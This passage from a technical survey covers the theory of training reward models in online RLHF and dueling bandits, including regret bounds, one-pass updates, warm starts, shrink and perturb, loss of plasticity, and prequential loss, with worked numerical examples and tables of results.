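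Their experiments follow a different schedule, retraining a network with two hidden layers of 50 units every 20 rounds with 50 gradient steps. The proof assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. One test function, $10(x^\top\theta)^2$, averages about 5.6 with five features and so violates the assumed range. The algorithms still had much lower regret than linear baselines. This result is encouraging for periodic retraining, but the theorem does not explain it.

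Labels from human raters also arrive late. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, assume that each label arrives within $M$ rounds with a known probability $\rho$, and discard labels that arrive later. Their neural algorithm, NDB-DF, retrains every round. If a label has arrived and the first action won, the target is $1/\rho$ instead of 1, or 1.25 when $\rho = 0.8$. If the first action lost or the label is missing, the target is 0. Once the $M$-round window has passed, the average target equals the true win probability.

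The proof again uses a confidence bound for wide networks, and it gives a regret bound of order $M\tilde d\sqrt T/(\rho s)$. If labels can take up to 1,000 rounds to arrive, the regret bound is 1,000 times as large as for immediate labels. FALCON+ has no such penalty for labels that arrive before the epoch ends.

In simulations and on 29 prompt-optimization tasks, NDB-DF had lower regret than a version that trains only on the labels that have arrived, without reweighting them. This is somewhat surprising because, in the paper's model, a label's chance of arriving does not depend on which action won, so ignoring missing labels loses data but does not bias the win probabilities. Reweighting would matter more if, say, raters took longer over close comparisons that one side tends to win.

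| Algorithm | When the model changes | Guarantee in the proof | Where the link penalty appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMaxDB | after every comparison | next-input | nowhere |
| AURORA | after every queried comparison | next-input, on queried rounds | in $\beta$ |
| SI-CDB and GINOP | exact refit every round | in-sample, plus an eluder dimension | lower-order term |
| NDB-UCB | every round in theory, every 20 in experiments | confidence bound for wide networks | leading term |
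| NDB-DF | every round, on arrived labels | confidence bound for wide networks | leading term |

A later algorithm, Neural-ADB, chooses the prompts as well as the pairs and retrains after every comparison. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest reward gap of Neural-ADB's final policy by order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$. This bound suits a team that collects data first and deploys later, but it does not cover reward lost during collection.

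### An epoch schedule for comparisons

None of these theorems covers a reward network that stays frozen for thousands of comparisons. FALCON's analysis covers this case for numerical rewards, but there seems to be no published counterpart for contextual duels. Sekhari and colleagues suggest replacing their online oracle with a batch oracle when contexts are random, but leave this to future work.

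Qin and Zhang's epoch-based framework allows a link function, but only for the reward of a single action. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) applies FALCON-type epochs to sets of actions whose rewards add up. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) makes comparisons in a few large batches, but only for a fixed set of $K$ actions without contexts. *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021) limits how often a neural bandit updates its policy, but for ordinary rewards rather than pairwise preferences.

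For Bradley-Terry preferences, much of FALCON+'s proof seems to carry over. Suppose the learner draws both actions independently from the same inverse-gap-weighted probabilities $p_m$, and refits on the latest epoch. Let $e(a)$ be the error in the predicted reward of action $a$ in a given context. Comparisons reveal only differences, but for independent draws

$$\mathbb E_{a,b\sim p_m}\big[(e(a)-e(b))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p_m}\big(e(a)\big).$$

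If the errors on differences are small, $e(a)$ is therefore nearly the same for all actions, apart from those the learner rarely tries. An error shared by every action in a context changes no decision and cancels when the proof compares two decision rules. Simchi-Levi and Xu's Cauchy-Schwarz step and induction over epochs then work with the variance in place of the squared error. If the oracle's excess log loss is at most $\varepsilon(n)$, the average variance is at most $\varepsilon(n)/\sigma'(D)$. Regret per action per round would be of order $\sqrt{K\varepsilon(n)/\sigma'(D)}$, so differences up to 5 would add a factor of about 12.

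Removing that factor from the leading term would need new work. Zhang and colleagues' argument requires small errors on the particular pair compared in each round, while FALCON's proof bounds only the error averaged over contexts. Inverse gap weighting also gives poor actions some probability by design, and those actions produce saturated comparisons.

Preferences with cycles are harder to handle because, without a score for each action, the error on a pair no longer splits into one error per action. The data must therefore cover the pair itself. If the learner tries each of two actions 1% of the time, it compares them only about once in 5,000 rounds, yet the next refit may change the predicted equilibrium so that this pair matters. Saha and Krishnamurthy identify a related barrier for learners without realizability. The known efficient methods estimate the regret of every policy in the class,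 and in a dueling bandit, collecting enough data to do that can itself cause large regret.

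## Online RLHF theory: full refits and one-pass updates of the reward model

Dueling-bandit algorithms compete with the best action or with a perfectly informed opponent. RLHF usually has a more modest target. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the language model after supervised fine-tuning, and maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy:

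$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r^*(x,a)] - \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x))$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For any reward function $r$, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_r(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}}{Z_r(x)},$$

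where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. KL-regularized regret is the total of $J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_t)$ over all rounds, so the benchmark $\pi_{r^*}$ is itself a random policy that stays near the reference.

The penalty lets theorists avoid the factor of $\sqrt K$ that makes ordinary bandit bounds useless for language models. Bounds for the penalized problem can instead depend on how far a policy may move from the reference policy.

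### Greedy sampling with a refit after every comparison

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a simple loop:

1. Draw a prompt, one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a rater which answer is better.
3. Fit a reward function $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
4. Use $\pi_{\hat r}$ as the next policy.

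The method is greedy in that it adds no bonus for uncertainty to $\hat r$. The policy still samples its answers at random.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1, independent prompts from one distribution, and a finite class $\mathcal F$ that contains the true reward function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the proof bounds KL-regularized regret by

$$4\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\, d_E \log(|\mathcal F|\,T/\delta),$$

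where $d_E$ is an eluder dimension. For a fixed class, regret therefore grows like $\log T$, whereas no algorithm can beat $\sqrt T$ in general without the penalty.

The core of the proof is a bound on the loss in a single round. If $e(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ is the reward error, then

$$J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \eta\, e^{2\eta}\; \mathbb E_{x,\;a\sim\pi_{\hat r},\;b\sim\pi_0}\Big[\big(e(x,a) - e(x,b)\big)^2\Big].$$

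The loss grows with the square of the reward error because the penalized objective is smooth around its maximum. With the penalty, a reward error of 0.01 shifts the probabilities only slightly and causes a loss of order $\eta \times 0.01^2$, whereas without it the same error can switch the choice to a worse answer and lower the reward by up to 0.02.

The factor $e^{2\eta}$ comes from the limit that the penalty places on the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, both $e^{\eta r}$ and $Z_r$ lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, so

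$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

The probabilities that any two policies produced by the loop assign to an answer therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. An answer that is common now cannot have been very rare in earlier rounds, so the old comparisons stay relevant. Maximum likelihood keeps the total error on those comparisons small, and the eluder dimension limits how often a new pair can reveal an error that was not apparent from them. The squared error then falls roughly like $1/t$, so its sum over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\log T$.

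The theorem states the factor as $e^\eta$, but its proof gives $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$. The proof also converts errors in win probability into reward errors using the inverse slope of the logistic function, but it should use the square of that inverse slope. Correcting this makes the bound about five times larger. Wu and colleagues also prove a $\log T$ rate for general preferences, which may contain cycles, but the factor in that proof is of order $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$.

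### Mild and weak penalties

The paper's experiments use $\eta$ from 1 to 3, but language-model training often uses much weaker penalties. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites values of $1/\eta$ of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are good and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0.

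| Penalty $1/\eta$ | Largest increase in an answer's probability, $e^\eta$ | Factor $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ in the bound | Good answers under the best penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 80 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 1.2 million | 60% |
| 0.02 | $5\times10^{21}$ times | $1.5\times10^{46}$ | almost 100% |

If rewards span a range of 5 instead of 1, the exponents are five times as large.

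The guarantee is strongest when $\eta$ is small, which is also when the policy has least to gain from learning. With $\eta = 1$, a policy that stays at the reference has a regret of at most 1/8 per round, because KL-regularized regret equals $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{r^*})$, averaged over prompts. For a million reward functions, $d_E = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for greedy sampling drops below that level after about 190,000 comparisons, or about a million with the corrected constant. With $\eta = 50$, it stays above the trivial bound for about $10^{49}$ comparisons.

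This also resolves an apparent conflict with FALCON, whose proof does not allow a softmax policy because such a policy tries unpromising actions too rarely. Greedy sampling uses a softmax, but a mild penalty keeps every answer reasonably likely, and the benchmark policy is also a softmax. As the penalty weakens, unpromising answers are again sampled too rarely, which is reflected in the growth of $e^{2\eta}$.

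Nobody has shown that the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling, and Wu and colleagues leave the question open. In their simulations with linear rewards, six actions and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than methods with an uncertainty bonus. These simulations provide little evidence about how greedy sampling performs under weak penalties.

### Approximate fits and less frequent refits

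The proof relies on the in-sample guarantee and assumes an exact maximum-likelihood fit. As with least squares, if the fit's total training loss exceeds that of the true reward function by $E$, the bound on the in-sample error only loosens, from $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ to $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta) + E$. With a million functions and $\delta = 0.05$, $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ is 16.8, and an average excess of 0.001 per comparison adds 25.6 after 25,600 comparisons. If that average excess never shrinks, the regret bound becomes linear in $T$.

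The single-round inequality applies more widely than the theorem because it holds however $\hat r$ was obtained. Its right side is the expected squared error on the pair that the loop is about to compare. An online oracle whose total squared error on reward differences is at most $R(T)$ would therefore give expected regret of at most $\eta e^{2\eta}R(T)$, without inverse gap weighting or any other exploration rule.

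The inequality also covers a policy that stays fixed between refits. If the reward network has a fresh-data error of $\varepsilon(n)$ on the latest epoch's comparisons, the next policy loses at most $\eta e^{2\eta}\varepsilon(n)$ per round. This bound does not involve the eluder dimension, because the bounded ratio transfers the error from the old policy to the new one. When epochs double in length and $\varepsilon(n)$ is of order $\log|\mathcal F|/n$, each epoch adds about the same regret, so total regret again grows like $\log T$. Refitting on only the latest batch of fixed size $b$ gives linear regret, as with FALCON+, but at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon(b)$ instead of $\sqrt{\varepsilon(b)}$.

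An SGD fit with a small enough $\varepsilon(n)$ also works here. In a closely related offline result, Wu and colleagues prove that if a fixed dataset covers the reference policy's answers well, the loss of the resulting policy is of order $1/n$.

A weaker point in the argument is its assumption that training produces exactly the policy $\pi_{\hat r}$. An only approximately optimized policy may make some answers far more or far less likely than the formula allows, even if its average KL divergence looks normal. The next batch might then lack the comparisons that would reveal an error.

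### Bounded regret for the top-ranked answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, improves the rate from $\log T$ to a constant by changing the measure of regret. Temperature-zero regret is the reward lost by always giving the answer that the fitted reward function ranks first instead of the best one. This measure suits a team that wants to use the reward network for ranking. It does not measure the quality of the answers shown to raters during training, which still come from the random policy.

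The theorem requires realizability, independent prompts and an exact maximum-likelihood fit after every round. The class of reward functions must be compact, which roughly means that finitely many functions can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy. Every function in the class must also score one answer above all others by at least a fixed margin for almost every prompt.

Under these conditions, any reward function that ranks a wrong answer first often enough to cause regret has an expected log loss at least a fixed amount $\gamma_0$ higher than that of the true one on comparisons from the reference policy. Because the ratio is bounded, the gap on the loop's own comparisons is at least $\gamma = e^{-4\eta B}\gamma_0$ for rewards between $-B$ and $B$. The probability that the fit selects such a function falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The sum of these probabilities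 is finite, so total regret stays below a constant however long the run is.

With $\eta = B = 1$ and $\gamma_0 = 0.01$, that constant makes the bound at least 47 billion times the largest reward gap. For a language model, $\gamma_0$ could be far smaller. If the reference policy almost never produces the best answer, a reward function that is wrong only about that answer has almost the same expected loss as the true reward function.

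The margin condition is even more restrictive for neural networks. Two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must rank the same answer first. A network's rewards usually change continuously with its weights, so as we gradually change one network's weights into another's, the top answer can change only if some network in between violates the margin. The class of all networks with bounded weights therefore satisfies the condition only if all its networks agree on the best answers. The theorem is nontrivial for finite classes and other classes that split into separate pieces.

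Like the in-sample argument, the proof starts from the training loss on adaptively collected data. Its assumption of an exact fit seems easier to relax, though, because the fit only has to rule out functions whose expected loss is worse by $\gamma$. An average training loss within a small fraction of $\gamma$ of the minimum should be enough, even if the excess never shrinks. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 0.00018, so SGD would have to come very close to the minimum.

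Kang simulates linear rewards with six answers and 25 parameters, on a problem where the best answer always leads by at least 0.27. Each refit starts from the previous estimate and runs at most 50 optimizer iterations. In 50 runs at each of $\eta = 1$, 2 and 3, temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. The simulation violates the theorem's conditions because the fitted class includes a function that ties all the answers and the optimizer is not exact. It still suggests that approximate, warm-started refits can find the best answer quickly in a small problem.

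### One-pass updates of a linear reward

Refitting the reward model after every comparison takes more and more computation as the data accumulate. In round $t$, each gradient step processes all $t$ comparisons, and reaching the required accuracy takes about $\log t$ steps, so the refit requires on the order of $t\log t$ gradient evaluations on single comparisons. Ignoring constants, 30,000 rounds require about four billion such evaluations in total.

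In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) replace the refit with an update that uses each comparison once and then discards it. Time and storage per round do not grow with $t$. They assume a linear reward, $r(x,a) = \langle\theta^*, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, with known, fixed features $\phi$, as when a team freezes every layer of a pretrained model but the last.

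Let $z_t$ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise. The method keeps a weight vector $\theta_t$ and a matrix $A_t$, which starts as a multiple of the identity. The update has three steps, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\rho$ is the step size.

1. Add the new comparison's curvature to the matrix:
$$\tilde A_t = A_t + \rho\,\sigma'(\langle\theta_t,z_t\rangle)\,z_tz_t^\top.$$
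2. Take a gradient step on the log loss, rescaled by the inverse of that matrix:
$$\theta_t' = \theta_t - \rho\,\tilde A_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(\langle\theta_t,z_t\rangle) - y_t\big)z_t.$$
If the result lies outside the ball of allowed weights, replace it with the closest point in the ball, measuring distance with $\tilde A_t$. This gives $\theta_{t+1}$.
3. Store the curvature at the new weights:
$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \sigma'(\langle\theta_{t+1},z_t\rangle)\,z_tz_t^\top.$$

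This is a form of online mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that can measure distance differently from round to round. Here the matrix defines a local norm, so the weights move little in directions that many earlier comparisons have covered, where the curvature is large, and a lot in new directions. The matrix summarizes the past comparisons that a full refit would process again.

The proof shows that with high probability, in every round,

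$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{A_t}^2 = \lambda\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 + \sum_{s<t}\sigma'(\langle\theta_{s+1},z_s\rangle)\,\langle\theta_t-\theta^*, z_s\rangle^2$$

is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ is the initial scale of the matrix. The sum is the in-sample error in reward differences, weighted by the slope of the logistic function. The one-pass method therefore has a form of the in-sample guarantee on adaptively chosen pairs, without an exact optimum or stored data.

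For linear rewards, this also gives a next-input guarantee. The error on a new pair can be large only if its feature difference points in a direction that earlier pairs have barely covered, and there are only $d$ independent directions. The total squared error on next inputs is of order $\kappa d^2$ up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function, the source of the link penalty in dueling bandits.

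For use during deployment, Li and colleagues choose pairs of answers in the same way as NDB-UCB, but calculate the confidence bonus from the matrix. Counting the average reward lost by the two answers, without a KL penalty, they prove regret of order

$$d\sqrt{\kappa T},$$

up to logarithms. An earlier method with full refits had $d\kappa\sqrt T$. With the 4,096 features of their experiments and reward differences of at most 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound only falls below the trivial one after about 85 million comparisons.

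### Experiments with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B

The version that Li and colleagues run on language models, unlike the one they analyse, leaves out the projection and never stores the matrix. It approximates the rescaled gradient using repeated products between the current loss's curvature and a vector, and adds a damping term that grows during training to stand in for past curvature.

In one experiment, each method could select only 6,400 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, which contains about 64,000 prompts. The methods chose them at random or by looking for informative pairs. The baseline trained the reward model by maximum likelihood with SGD.

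| Training and selection | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B time | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, active | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, active | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

One-pass training took about 30% as long and reached similar accuracy. With random selection, it was about half a point less accurate on both Llama and Qwen, within the reported variation of 0.5 to 0.6 points. Active selection raised its accuracy by 1.5 points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen. In a separate test on 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss and a higher evaluation accuracy than the baseline.

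These accuracies come from a fixed dataset, not from answers that a newly trained policy would write. The simulated deployment experiment is closer to the RLHF loop because it processes the data in 20 successive chunks and selects new answer pairs in each. In that experiment, the proposed selection rule earned more reward than choosing a random pair, the two best answers, or the best and worst answers. The rule ranks sampled answers by predicted reward instead of calculating the uncertainty in the theorem.

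If a team instead used ordinary projected gradient steps on the last layer, it would lose the $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ rate and have only Foster and Rakhlin's weaker guarantee for such updates. The one-pass guarantee fails once the earlier layers also change, because the matrix describes directions in the old feature space. Li and colleagues leave the case of changing features to future work.

For a last layer with 4,096 features, the exact matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 32 bits per entry. That is small compared with a model of eight billion parameters, so a team that freezes the features could run the theorem's update without the approximations.

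### Adding exploration to the reward fit

Weak penalties leave room for a policy to stop trying good answers. Several methods counter this by making the reward fit itself optimistic. One is value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which chooses $r$ to maximize

$$\sum_{s\le t}\log P_r(\text{choice}_s) + \alpha\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\tfrac1\eta\log Z_r(x) - \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}[r(x,a)]\Big].$$

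The first term is the usual log-likelihood. The second is large if the best penalized policy under $r$ would do much better than a calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the method therefore favors one for which this improvement is large.

A regression oracle isn't enough for this fit. Even for linear rewards, the log-likelihood is concave while $\log Z_r$ is convex, so their sum can have several local maxima. The gradient of $\log Z_r$ is an average over answers from $\pi_r$, so each reward update partly involves solving the policy-training problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network, avoids that calculation by expressing the reward in terms of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The extra term then becomes an average over the calibration policy's answers, but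 the combined objective still isn't ordinary regression.

An exact maximizer still satisfies a version of the in-sample guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, its total training loss exceeds that of the true reward function by at most $2\alpha r_{\max}$. An SGD fit may also have low training loss, and hence a small in-sample error, without being the optimistic reward function that the regret proof requires.

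Optimism can also fail when the fit is exact. Li and Yan give an example with three answers and no prompts, where the first answer earns 1 and the other two earn 0. VPO draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. If the policy has not yet tried the good answer, the extra term can favour the two bad ones, because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain and comparing them with each other never resolves that uncertainty. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $1/\eta = 0.1$, the method has at least a 16% chance of losing at least 0.5 per round for about 11,000 rounds.

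Drawing the second answer from the reference policy does not always help. If the reference almost always gives a terrible answer, the first answer wins nearly every comparison, so the labels contain little information. Li and Yan prove that optimistic methods with this sampling rule can also take exponentially long to recover. Greedy sampling pairs its answers the same way, so it may have a similar problem, but the proposition covers only methods with an exploration term.

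Their own algorithm compares an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and measures optimism relative to the current one. Its regret grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta = 1/\eta$, and its bound is polynomial in the model parameters. At $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is about 0.505, so regret grows faster than the $\log T$ of greedy sampling, but the bound avoids the factor of $10^{46}$. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents another algorithm, SE-POPO, whose data requirements grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the reward range.

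The bound in Li and Yan's theorem, however, again depends on the number of actions, $K$. The theorem covers a single decision problem without prompts, and one term in the bound is of order $K^2r_{\max}\sqrt{T\log T}$. For 16 candidate answers and $r_{\max} = 1$, that term alone exceeds $T$ for about the first 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. If the actions are all $10^{70}$ possible responses, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

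## Networks retrained on growing datasets: warm starts and next-step loss

The theorems so far assume an error bound for the reward model. Experiments can show how ordinary networks behave when engineers keep retraining them as data arrive. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, whose labels contain little noise. Some measure the error on fresh data after a warm start, which is relevant to the offline guarantee, and others measure the next-step loss, which is relevant to the online guarantee.

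### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split each image dataset at random into two halves. They trained a network to convergence on the first half, then continued training it on both halves. For comparison, they trained a second network on both halves, starting from new random weights. The two networks fitted the training data about equally well, but the warm-started one usually did worse on new images.

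| Dataset | Model and optimizer | Accuracy, fresh start | Accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | ResNet-18, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| SVHN | three-layer network, Adam | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

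Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, showed no significant gap. A reward network with every layer frozen except the last should therefore not have this problem.

Both halves come from the same distribution, and both networks have almost no in-sample error. The warm start weakens the guarantee on fresh data, which is the one FALCON+ relies on. On CIFAR-10 with Adam, it raises the test error from 22.0% to 25.6%, a relative increase of 16%. If the squared error rises in the same proportion, FALCON+'s regret bound rises by only 8%, because the bound depends on the square root of the squared error.

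Repeated warm starts do more harm than a single one. Ash and Adams also fed CIFAR-10 to a ResNet 1,000 images at a time and trained to convergence after each batch. The gap between warm and fresh starts widened as the data accumulated.

The usual remedies didn't help much. Stopping the first round of training early didn't solve the problem, because a few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. Regularization improved both warm-started and fresh networks but left a gap between them. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that they had lost most of what they learned in the first round.

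### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams found a simple fix, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiply the old weights by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}.$$

In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, $\lambda = 0.6$ gave the same accuracy as fresh starts and took much less training time. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave higher accuracy than fresh starts and were still faster.

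Their explanation is that a warm-started network already fits the old data, so the new examples produce much larger gradients and dominate training. Shrinking the network's weights makes its predictions less confident on all examples, which restores the gradients from the old ones.

In a network with $L$ layers, ReLU units and no biases or normalization, shrinking all weights by a factor $\lambda$ multiplies every output by $\lambda^L$, so a reward network would still rank answers in the same order. With three layers and $\lambda = 0.6$, a reward difference of 2 would become 0.43, and the predicted win probability would fall from 88% to 61%. The network therefore needs more training before anyone uses its probabilities, so shrinking suits periodic refits better than updates after every label. Transformers contain normalization layers, so the effect on their outputs is harder to predict.

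Later work confirms that the old weights are useful after some adjustment. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a ResNet on 70 of CIFAR-100's classes and then on all 100. Plain continued training was slower and less accurate than training from scratch, while shrink and perturb was faster and more accurate. To shrink and perturb they then added a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, sampled the easiest and hardest old images less often, and shortened the learning-rate schedule. The combination matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), raising the learning rate again can also close the gap with training from scratch, but the full benefit requires keeping the weights from growing during the first round.

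### Loss of plasticity in language models

For a reward network, retraining from scratch normally means going back to the pretrained language model, not to random weights. Recent experiments show that this difference matters for language models. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT model with 0.1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of Wikipedia and web text. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the model did in the second. Even so, resetting to random weights was worse than a plain warm start, the opposite of what they saw with images. Shrink and perturb beat both. Their method, which moves each weight matrix to approximately the nearest one with orthonormal columns, did better still. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that shrinking the weights and adding noise also help when engineers enlarge a small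 trained model.

Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn from new data "loss of plasticity". Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how fast its loss fell. In the larger models, the other languages helped at first. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The onset came after roughly

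$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of five billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, this gives 1.8 trillion tokens. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the language mixture stayed constant, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

The extrapolation agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarize it, one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of pretraining, but seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent effect at that point.

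Preference datasets are tiny on this scale. If each answer has 500 tokens, 25,600 comparisons contain about 26 million tokens, or half a percent of one block. Reward-model training alone is unlikely to reach the onset, although pretraining may already have done so. A warm-start gap is still possible, since one appeared in image networks after a few epochs on a small dataset. None of these studies compares a warm-started reward network with one restarted from the pretrained model, the comparison an RLHF team would need.

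The choice of pretrained model may matter too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Models pretrained with more than the standard amount performed better after fine-tuning, in some cases even though the extra decay had raised their loss before fine-tuning.

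### Next-step loss as prediction regret

Test accuracy after a refit can't show how much error a network made along the way. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, measured that directly. Let $p_t$ be the network's prediction rule after it has trained on the first $t-1$ examples. They add up the next-step log loss over the whole sequence:

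$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_t(y_t \mid x_t).$$

This total is the prequential description length, the amount of information needed to send the labels to a receiver who has the inputs and can repeat the same training. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Subtracting the total log loss of the best fixed model gives the prediction regret for log loss.

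A large network can memorize every label, so the best fixed network has almost no loss and the regret against it is nearly the whole description length. The true function $f^*$ is a more informative benchmark. For binary labels, Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared error of a predicted probability by half the expected excess log loss. The total next-input error that must be bounded for SquareCB is therefore at most half the expected excess of $L_{\text{preq}}$ over the loss of $f^*$.

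Nobody knows the loss of $f^*$ on real data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) replace it with the final network's average loss on fresh test data in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They measure the area between the next-step loss curve and that final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also uses this picture. A team can compute the area from the first-pass losses in a training log and the final network's test loss. If the labels are random and the network learns nothing useful, the expected area is zero.

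### Refits, fine-tuning and replay

Bornschein and colleagues compared three ways to train along the sequence:

- **From scratch at growing intervals.** At each of a series of increasingly spaced points, they train a new network on all the data so far. It then predicts every label up to the next point without changing.
- **Continued fine-tuning.** The schedule is the same, but each round starts from the previous network's weights.
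- **Small-batch updates with replay.** The network predicts each new small batch, trains on it once, and also takes gradient steps on older examples.

Several "replay streams" read the old data from disk, which avoids holding all of it in memory. Each stream moves through the sequence in order and occasionally jumps back to the beginning. A jump probability of $1/t$ at position $t$ makes the replay approximately uniform over the past.

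The experiments tested 250 random settings of each method on two small datasets of characters and photos and on CIFAR-100, and 100 settings on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Replay gave the shortest description length at almost every compute budget. The next table compares good replay runs with earlier published results, which were obtained by retraining from scratch at intervals. The last column shows the compute for ordinary training on the full dataset.

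| Dataset and network | Earlier result (nats) | With replay (nats) | Replay compute (operations) | Ordinary training (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 2,800 | 2,100 | $4.5\times10^{14}$ | $3.2\times10^{14}$ |
| CIFAR-10, VGG++ | 31,400 | 22,100 | $5.9\times10^{15}$ | $8.0\times10^{15}$ |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | none | 87,000 | $2.5\times10^{16}$ | $4.3\times10^{16}$ |
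| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.32 million | 2.21 million | $8.5\times10^{17}$ | $1.9\times10^{18}$ |

With manual tuning and more compute, the ImageNet figure fell to 1.93 million. On CIFAR-10, 22,100 nats over 50,000 images is 0.44 per image. The final network's test loss was 0.24, so the excess is about 10,000 nats. A reward network starts from pretrained weights and predicts only two outcomes, so its excess could be much smaller.

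The exception was CIFAR-100 at large compute budgets, where training from scratch at intervals did best. After each restart, the new network predicted better than the one trained with replay, while the fine-tuned network only roughly matched the replay one. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the warm-start gap is the cause. They saw fainter signs of it on other datasets and knew of no technique that reliably removed it.

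Limiting how much old data the network could replay greatly increased the description length. On ImageNet, too much replay also increased it. Nearly uniform replay worked best on these shuffled datasets.

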